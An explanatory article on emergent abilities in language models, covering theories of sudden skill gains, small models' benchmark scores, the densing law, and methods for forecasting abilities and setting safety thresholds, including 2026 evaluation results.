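Skill 50 appears all at once at 50 million parameters. But only about one token in 4,100 requires it, so learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0007. Thousands of such small drops together look like a smooth curve. The loss of real models falls much more slowly than in this example, because α is far smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 in the Pythia models.

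The theory could also explain the different curves in BIG-Bench. A score should jump if the task depends on one quantum, or on several that models learn at about the same size, and rise steadily if the task depends on many quanta with very different frequencies.

The researchers built an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems, some much more common than others. Networks learned each problem suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows the mechanism can work, but the dataset had exactly the structure the theory assumes.

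The evidence from language models is weaker. As the Pythia models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler assumption, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size. They also tried to identify quanta by grouping tokens that affected a model's weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty of at least 0.2 makes this a weak test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

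One of the groups contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Baherwani and colleagues tested a similar skill, continuing a numbered list, and found that models learned it abruptly. But models of the same size learned it at different times depending on the random seed, so frequency in the training data can't be the only thing that determines when a skill appears.

### Skills that depend on one another

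Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, although they accept that some skills may build on others. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) build their theory around structure that tasks share. They call an ability emergent only if the model improves sharply on several tasks at once, and does so when it learns something that all of them require.

Researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with its own grammar and with rules about which words can go together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. Once the models had learned the grammar and these rules, their performance on narrower tasks began to improve suddenly.

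To explain the timing, Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join into a large network. Here, the connections are links between things and properties that appear together in the model's training data. A few links form only small groups. Beyond a threshold, most of the things and properties quickly join one large group, which could let a model judge combinations that were not in its training data. If the links are random, the threshold is about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 900 things and 400 properties, there are 360,000 possible pairs, so the threshold is about 600 links. Four times as many properties would double the threshold to about 1,200. The researchers report that their percolation model correctly predicted how the point at which the ability appeared would shift when they changed the structure of the data.

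Percolation is a phase transition in the mathematical sense. Researchers often compare jumps in ability to phase transitions such as melting, which physicists describe using an order parameter, a quantity that tracks a system's structure as it changes. Hong and Hong (2025) explain in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that this quantity jumps in a first-order transition, such as boiling, but grows continuously from zero after a critical point in a second-order transition. The MMLU scores that Du and colleagues plotted against loss look more like the second-order kind, because they are flat at first and then climb gradually. The comparison is useful because it encourages researchers to look for the structure that changes. But a network in training is not a physical system in thermal equilibrium, so a sharp rise in a score is not enough to show that the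 physics of phase transitions applies.

A third theory concerns combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue mathematically from the scaling laws that models should become competent at these combinations at nearly the same scale as at the basic skills. This is much earlier than one might expect, since the chances of success on each skill multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer.

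The three theories make different predictions:

| Theory | What determines when an ability appears | What should appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (Michaud and colleagues) | How often the training data requires the skill | Skills of similar frequency |
| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | When the model has learned enough of a shared structure | All tasks that depend on that structure |
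| Skill composition (Arora and Goyal) | The fall in overall loss | Basic skills and their combinations |

Adding more examples of one rare skill to the training data could help distinguish quantization from percolation. If skills are independent, only that skill should appear earlier. If the skill shares structure with other tasks, the extra examples might make the model learn those tasks earlier too. Induction heads fit the shared-structure account because they improve predictions wherever a text repeats itself. The separate drops in the linear-map task look more like independent quanta. Both theories may be right, but about different abilities.

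None of these experiments explains a particular jump in GPT-3 or PaLM. The transplants used simple tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters, and the work on parity, modular addition and percolation used artificial data. Google's PAIR research group says in an introduction to grokking that it isn't yet clear how to apply such methods to the largest language models.

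## Does an ability require a certain number of parameters?

In 2022, only models with tens of billions of parameters or more could answer exam questions on many subjects, and written reasoning helped only those with about 100 billion or more. Much smaller models now have both abilities, so these thresholds were not fixed requirements, though people often read them that way.

### Small models on the 2022 tests

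In the 2022 survey, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) gives MMLU scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which have not yet been trained further for use as assistants. Alibaba reports in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens. The compute figures for Qwen3 below use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

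| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.8% |

The last three scores are for compressed copies, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. Rounding lowered the smallest model's score by at least 5 points, so the original versions of the other three probably score higher than the copies.

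The number of parameters needed to beat chance on MMLU has fallen much more than the amount of compute. Among the GPT-3 models, only the largest clearly beat chance. Qwen3-0.6B also does, with about 1/300 as many parameters but about 40 percent as much training compute, because Alibaba trained it on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. This fits the earlier finding that models with the same loss score about the same, whatever their size.

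Models also now benefit from written reasoning at smaller sizes. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the math score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. Qwen3 models have an optional "thinking mode", in which they write a long piece of reasoning before answering. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later Alibaba model family that also processes images, lists Qwen3's results with and without thinking mode on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

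| Model | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3% | 58.1% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.0% | 70.4% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 74.6% | 11.2 points |

The smallest model gained the most. A model may write out some reasoning even with thinking mode off, so the comparison is probably between short and long reasoning.

Small models can also solve much harder problems than the school-level ones used in 2022. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5 percent on AIME 2026. The model has 5 billion parameters, but more than half of them are in lookup tables with values for each token, and Google counts only 2.3 billion as "effective".

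High scores could be due to contamination, meaning the training data contained the test questions. This is a serious concern for MMLU, which has been public for years. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the AIME result, because Gemma 4's pre-training data end in January 2025, though later stages of training may have used newer material.

### Practice on the test format

A model can also do better because it was trained on similar questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

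The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, which could easily be chance.

To find out whether the newer models had memorized MMLU, the researchers changed its format. Normally, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's choice is whichever of the four answers it gives the highest probability. With this change, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1. If they had memorized the answers, they would probably have kept more of their lead, so they seem mainly to have become better at multiple choice.

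The team also measured how practice moves the threshold, using a formula in which accuracy stays at chance until training compute C reaches a certain level:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c)

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the logarithm of the threshold, and α is the rate of improvement after the threshold. For the older models, the MMLU threshold was about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the training compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly the training compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Using the Brier score without this extra training did not remove the threshold.

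The MMLU result is stronger evidence about format than the GSM8K result is. The multiple-choice practice contained only 30 million tokens, too few to teach 57 subjects. The math practice contained 200 million tokens of solved problems, which may well have taught the models some mathematics.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on written requests and good responses, probably lowers thresholds partly in the same way. Developers now include such material in pre-training too. Alibaba's synthetic training data for Qwen3 included question-answer pairs and instructions, so even the base models in the first table were probably trained on this format.

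### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that the reported abilities are not truly emergent. Based on more than 1,000 experiments, they attribute the abilities to a combination of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language.

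Dozens of apparently new abilities could be one general ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. This is plausible because many of the 2022 results came from few-shot prompts, which contain such examples. A large model might succeed at an unfamiliar task because it can work out from the examples what to do, while a small model can't.

However, this doesn't explain why size matters. Berti and colleagues write that in-context learning itself depends on scale, and a larger model can also store more information. An ability that comes from in-context learning can therefore still be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition.

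In-context learning doesn't always improve with size. In the experiments on induction heads, earlier text improved the predictions of models of very different sizes by about the same amount. This measures only one aspect of in-context learning, but the result makes it less likely that there is a simple link between in-context learning and the jumps in ability reported in 2022.

Lu and colleagues also concluded that people should not overestimate language models' abilities. Their paper appeared before developers widely trained models to reason at length. Some small models can now solve new competition problems, and memory and knowledge of language no longer seem enough to explain this.

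### Better data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Developers can make a small model more capable without adding parameters, for example by training it on more and better data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about twice as many tokens as it used for the previous version, Qwen2.5. It used one model to extract text from PDF files and others to write textbooks, questions and code. After a general first stage, the models trained on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with a larger share of science, code and reasoning. Alibaba reports that the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion, respectively.

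Another way is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text gives the student one correct token at each position, but a teacher can give a probability for every possible token. If the teacher gives 60 percent to "big" and 35 percent to "large", the student learns that both words fit. The student can train on text that the teacher wrote, or it can generate its own answers and be trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

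In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model instead attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A 1,000-token solution may be marked only right or wrong as a whole, while a teacher model can give feedback on every token. This is probably one reason why Alibaba found that distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for its small models and used less computation.

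The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives results for an update to Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off. They show how much post-training, the training that follows pre-training, can change a model's performance without changing its size.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, July 2025 update | Qwen3-8B, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 19.1% | 47.4% | 20.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.7% | 62.0% | 39.3% |
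| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 77.3% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The original models with 4 and 8 billion parameters differ little, while the update more than doubled the smaller model's AIME score. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning. Contamination is also harder to rule out here than for Gemma 4, because the 2025 competition took place before the update.

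Distillation lets a smaller model have an ability, but a larger model may still have to learn that ability first in order to teach it. Distillation also doesn't always produce an efficient model. When Tsinghua University researchers compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, only Gemma-2-9B performed better for its size than the original. The researchers suspected that the others had not been trained enough.

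### The densing law

That comparison comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, who tried to measure how quickly small models are improving. They define a model's capability density as follows:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / the model's actual parameters

If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

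To estimate the size of the equivalent reference model, the researchers first trained small models of six sizes and fitted a scaling law for their loss on the test answers. Most of these models scored at about chance on the tests, so the researchers used better-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. They could then convert any model's score to a loss, and that loss to a reference model size, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

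They applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, a version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall to about one-eleventh in a year.

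There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate. The largest of the six reference models trained for the scaling law had only 0.8 billion parameters, but a density of 3 for Gemma-2-9B implies a reference model with 27 billion, more than 30 times as many. The trend also follows the models with the highest density at each date, so the density of typical new models may rise more slowly.

More fundamentally, density ignores how much compute a developer spent on each parameter. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, but the two had used similar amounts of compute. When they trained every model on the test format, the apparent progress per unit of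 compute since November 2023 fell to a sixth of its earlier size.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination and training aimed at benchmarks can inflate density. Their results are good evidence that developers now need far fewer parameters for the same benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that models' general abilities are improving at the same rate.

### Unrelated facts need room

The densing law does not seem to apply to obscure facts. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened from general principles, so it has to store the year, and a given number of parameters can store only a limited amount. Li tested whether newer models know more such facts than older ones of the same size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically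 indistinguishable from zero.

Li also calculated how quickly scores on standard benchmarks rose at a fixed model size:

| Benchmark | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points |

The SimpleQA figure is based on only 10 models. Two researchers checked Li's work in the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After corrections, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, so Li's estimates for closed models are unreliable. But the lack of improvement over time held up in all their checks.

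Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 3 27B, an older model with more than five times as many parameters, show a similar difference between knowledge and reasoning. E2B scored higher on the mathematics test AIME 2026 (37.5 to 20.8 percent) and on a programming test (44.0 to 29.1). The older model scored higher on MMLU-Pro (67.6 to 60.0 percent) and on a multilingual version of MMLU. E2B's lead in mathematics may come largely from thinking mode, which Google introduced with Gemma 4.

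This limit on knowledge doesn't produce a threshold. In Li's tests, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, as larger models correctly answered more questions about rarer facts. A small model that can search the web can also look up facts it hasn't stored.

### Long calculations need depth or written steps

A network's depth, or number of layers, limits how long a calculation the model can do before writing anything. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it.

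Suppose a prompt describes a ball under one of five cups and then lists 200 swaps. A model that followed one swap per layer would need 200 layers. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which would take about eight rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and some calculations have no known shortcut like this.

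Writing out the steps largely removes the limit. If the model writes the ball's position after every swap, each position goes back in at the first layer, and the next step can start from it. A fairly shallow model can then follow a long list of swaps if it makes no mistakes. This may be why a row of dots did not help in the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments, since dots record no intermediate results.

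More parameters don't necessarily mean more layers. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36. A network can also pass its data through the same layers several times, which adds steps without adding parameters. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12 million parameters that does this. The model scored 35.4 overall on a benchmark for models trained on little text, compared with 37.4 for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

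The two models also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the repetition helped. The looped model did better on a test of grammar (71.2 against 65.2) but worse on entity tracking (15.8 against 19.1), which requires a model to follow objects as they change or move, like the ball under the cups. Extra steps should matter most for this kind of task, but the experiment gives no sign that repeating layers helped with it.

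## Can a new ability be forecast before the larger model is trained?

An ability that appears abruptly may still be predictable if measurements of smaller models indicate when it will appear. Developers want such forecasts before they pay for a large training run. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* adds that governments and economists want them too, to help decide on regulation and taxation.

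### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster trains several small models and fits a curve that gives the loss for any amount of training compute. A second curve then converts loss into a test score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write the two curves as follows:

loss = α × compute^(−β) + γ

score = a × σ(b × (loss − l₀)) + c

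σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, c is roughly the score from guessing, and l₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway through its rise. b sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The loss in these formulas is the model's loss on the benchmark's questions, not on general text.

Forecasting the loss works fairly well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that even partly trained small models still give good forecasts, according to MIT News. The forecast can go wrong if the loss curve bends, as LaMDA's did on phonetic transliteration. The slope of the curve also depends on which small models the forecaster includes.

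Converting loss into a score is harder. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model's loss on it is 2 × (compute/10²⁰)^(−0.15) + 0.5. As the loss falls, the score climbs from 25 to 100 percent with b = −10, but the forecaster doesn't know whether the midpoint is at a loss of 1.15 or 0.90.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Score if l₀ is 1.15 | Score if l₀ is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
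| 10²⁰ | 2.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 1.92 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²² | 1.50 | 27% | 25% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 86% | 45% |

The three small models score almost the same in both cases. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck can easily move a score by two points, so the forecaster can't tell which case is true. The large model's score differs by 41 points between the two cases, even though the forecast of its loss is perfect.

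The conversion can also change from one model to the next. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Training data may explain why Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss score about the same, since their models had all trained on the same mixture of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes supporting research, in which loss tracked ability across changes in size, network design and even vocabulary, as long as the training data stayed the same. Developers usually change the data between generations of models, so a conversion fitted to one generation may not apply to the next.

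### Wrong options and irregular tasks

In 2024, Schaeffer and others traced how scores are calculated on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five model families. The calculation starts with the probability a model gives to the correct option among all possible continuations. This is converted to that option's share of the probability given to the listed options, and then to a grade of right or wrong. With each step, the resulting measure was less closely related to training compute.

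Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast mainly because they also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 30 percent and the three wrong ones 25, 25 and 20 percent, so it answers correctly and gets a grade of 1. A larger model gives the correct option 40 percent but one wrong option 45 percent, so it answers incorrectly and gets a 0, even though its loss on the correct option is lower (0.92 instead of 1.20). A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, as well as that of the correct one. Schaeffer and others thought this might be possible, but they did not produce such a forecast for a large model.

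Many tasks don't follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, task performance closely fitted a linear law in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Other researchers have had more success. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute, so researchers could extrapolate it reliably. That work used controlled settings, which may explain much of the difference. A company planning its next model has less control because it usually wants to improve the data and the training method at once.

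### Finding a signal in small models

The best-known successful forecast of an ability is OpenAI's prediction of how well GPT-4 would write code. The test, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of training compute. For example, if this quantity halves with every tenfold increase in compute and a model passes 1 percent of the time, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute pass 10, 32 and 56 percent of the time. The scores rise steeply, but a forecaster can calculate the last two from the first two.

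OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The GPT-4 report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method worked only on problems that several small models could already solve some of the time, so it could not have predicted an ability that seemed completely absent in those models.

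In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) predicted the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a reported deviation of 0.05 percent. They based the prediction on the pass rates of small models, which can be so low that they look like zero on a small test. To measure these rates, they let a small model attempt a problem until it succeeded. A model that needs about 10,000 attempts per success has a pass rate of about 0.01 percent.

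Their target model was tiny compared with GPT-4, and performance on one task rose faster than their formula allowed. The method also requires a task where lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice test, a model that can't do the task soon picks the right letter by chance, so the number of attempts it needs reveals little about its ability.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They train small models further on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear in smaller models, much as practice on the test format did in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They vary the number of examples to measure how far the threshold at which it appears moves, then extrapolate back to a model without this training to estimate where the ability would appear in ordinary use.

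They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models already had the ability. In some cases it correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would beat chance. That is a short range, since PaLM used about eight times the training compute of GPT-3. But unlike OpenAI's method, this one can give a warning when every available model still scores at chance.

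### Forecasting methods from 2026

A forecaster can train a neural network to extrapolate, instead of choosing a formula in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

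A forecast with an average error this small can still miss a jump. If it is off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last one, the average error is also about 2 points. The one large error could matter more for safety than all the others.

Truong and colleagues instead borrow a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of whoever answers it. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

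σ(ability − difficulty)

and ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose ability rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. On a question of difficulty 3, models with abilities of 0 and 1 succeed 5 and 12 percent of the time, a gap that a small test might miss. On a question of difficulty 0, they succeed 50 and 73 percent of the time. The easy question therefore makes it possible to measure the improvement and to calculate that a model with an ability of 4 would succeed on the hard one 73 percent of the time.

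The researchers tested their method on 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. For each benchmark, they tried to predict which of two mixtures would produce the better billion-parameter model. With only 50 questions per benchmark, their method matched the best conventional method on three of the ten benchmarks and beat the conventional methods on four. They found no useful trend on the remaining three, where nearly all the questions were about equally difficult. In another experiment, they estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark's questions and used those estimates to predict the curve for the harder half fairly accurately.

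Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presents the method as a way to reduce the cost of predicting how the largest models will perform. The method was shown to reduce the number of test questions needed, but someone still has to train the small models. The largest model whose performance it was used to predict had a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

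The method also needs a difficulty rating for every question, based on how earlier models answered it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks. It can't rate the questions on a new and much harder test that every model has failed, and people often want forecasts most for such tests.

### Sudden passes in 2026

In several cases in 2026, a model failed a difficult test and its successor passed it within months. The two models may differ in data, training and network design as well as size, so these results don't prove that scale caused the new ability.

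ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the leading models scored under 1 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent in November, according to results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

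The September and November scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information the model keeps between moves. The choice of harness makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). The model still scored 62.7 percent without OpenAI's harness, so that headline overstates the harness's role.

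An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how a harness can hide an ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and shorten its record of the game when this became too long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels, with its parameters unchanged. A forecast based on the official scores would have started from too low a figure.

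The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an even sharper change in December. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range, a well-defended company network with no deliberately built-in weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

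AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. There were also so few runs that twelve successes out of twelve would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were only about 80 percent. Still, a change from no successes to success in every run is too large to be luck.

Tests of single skills showed a smaller change. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short challenges, each covering one kind of task. Average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting software flaws. Success at avoiding detection hardly changed, at 51 and 52 percent, but AISI's network had no defenders to avoid. An attack on a whole network succeeds only if many steps succeed, so modest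 gains on each step could produce a large change in the result. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the two organisations used different tests. AISI also saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Time and cost continued to fall after the pass rate had reached its maximum. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

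### A steady trend with abrupt results

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's success rate to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate.

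The time horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially for years. METR (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months and public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This change greatly affects forecasts, because a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold.

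The time horizon can rise steadily even if success on a particular task comes suddenly. Suppose eight tasks take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours, and each new model can do tasks twice as long as the last one could.

| Model | Longest task it can do | Tasks passed | Result on the 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 hours | 2 of 8 | Fails every time |
| Second | 4 hours | 3 of 8 | Fails every time |
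| Third | 8 hours | 4 of 8 | Fails every time |
| Fourth | 16 hours | 5 of 8 | Passes every time |

The number of tasks passed rises by one with each model. Someone who watched only the 16-hour task would see three models fail completely and the next one succeed completely. Real results are less tidy, but METR's data partly fit this pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

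To forecast when models will pass a test, you need to know how fast they are improving and how hard the test is. The trend shows only the first. AISI may have been surprised because it overestimated how hard Zero Energy would be for a model, even if models were improving about as fast as expected.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of that difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

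The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

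Even forecasts of the trend are difficult to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the longest on record was about 5 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too low. November's figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the comparison is rough because the figure comes from different tasks.

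### Safety tests that rely on thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol received the lower rating of "High", and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached the "Critical" range.

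Failing a test is weak evidence that a model is far from passing it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the same results on Zero Energy whether it needed one small improvement to succeed or many. A series of gradually harder tests is more informative, because there is usually one that the current model passes some of the time. Scores on individual skills and records of how far each attempt got can also show progress before the first complete success.

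Testers can also look for rare successes. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, a test with ten runs will almost certainly miss the ability, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should also use the best available harness, because a weaker one can miss an ability that an attacker could find. Further training on the task, as in the experiments by Snell and colleagues, can reveal an ability that is close to appearing.

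A safety margin has to depend on the pace of progress. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model whose time horizon is a quarter of the dangerous length is only about seven months from reaching it. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the estimated date would shift by more than four months. A developer that needs several months to prepare new safeguards would therefore have to start well before any model passes the test.

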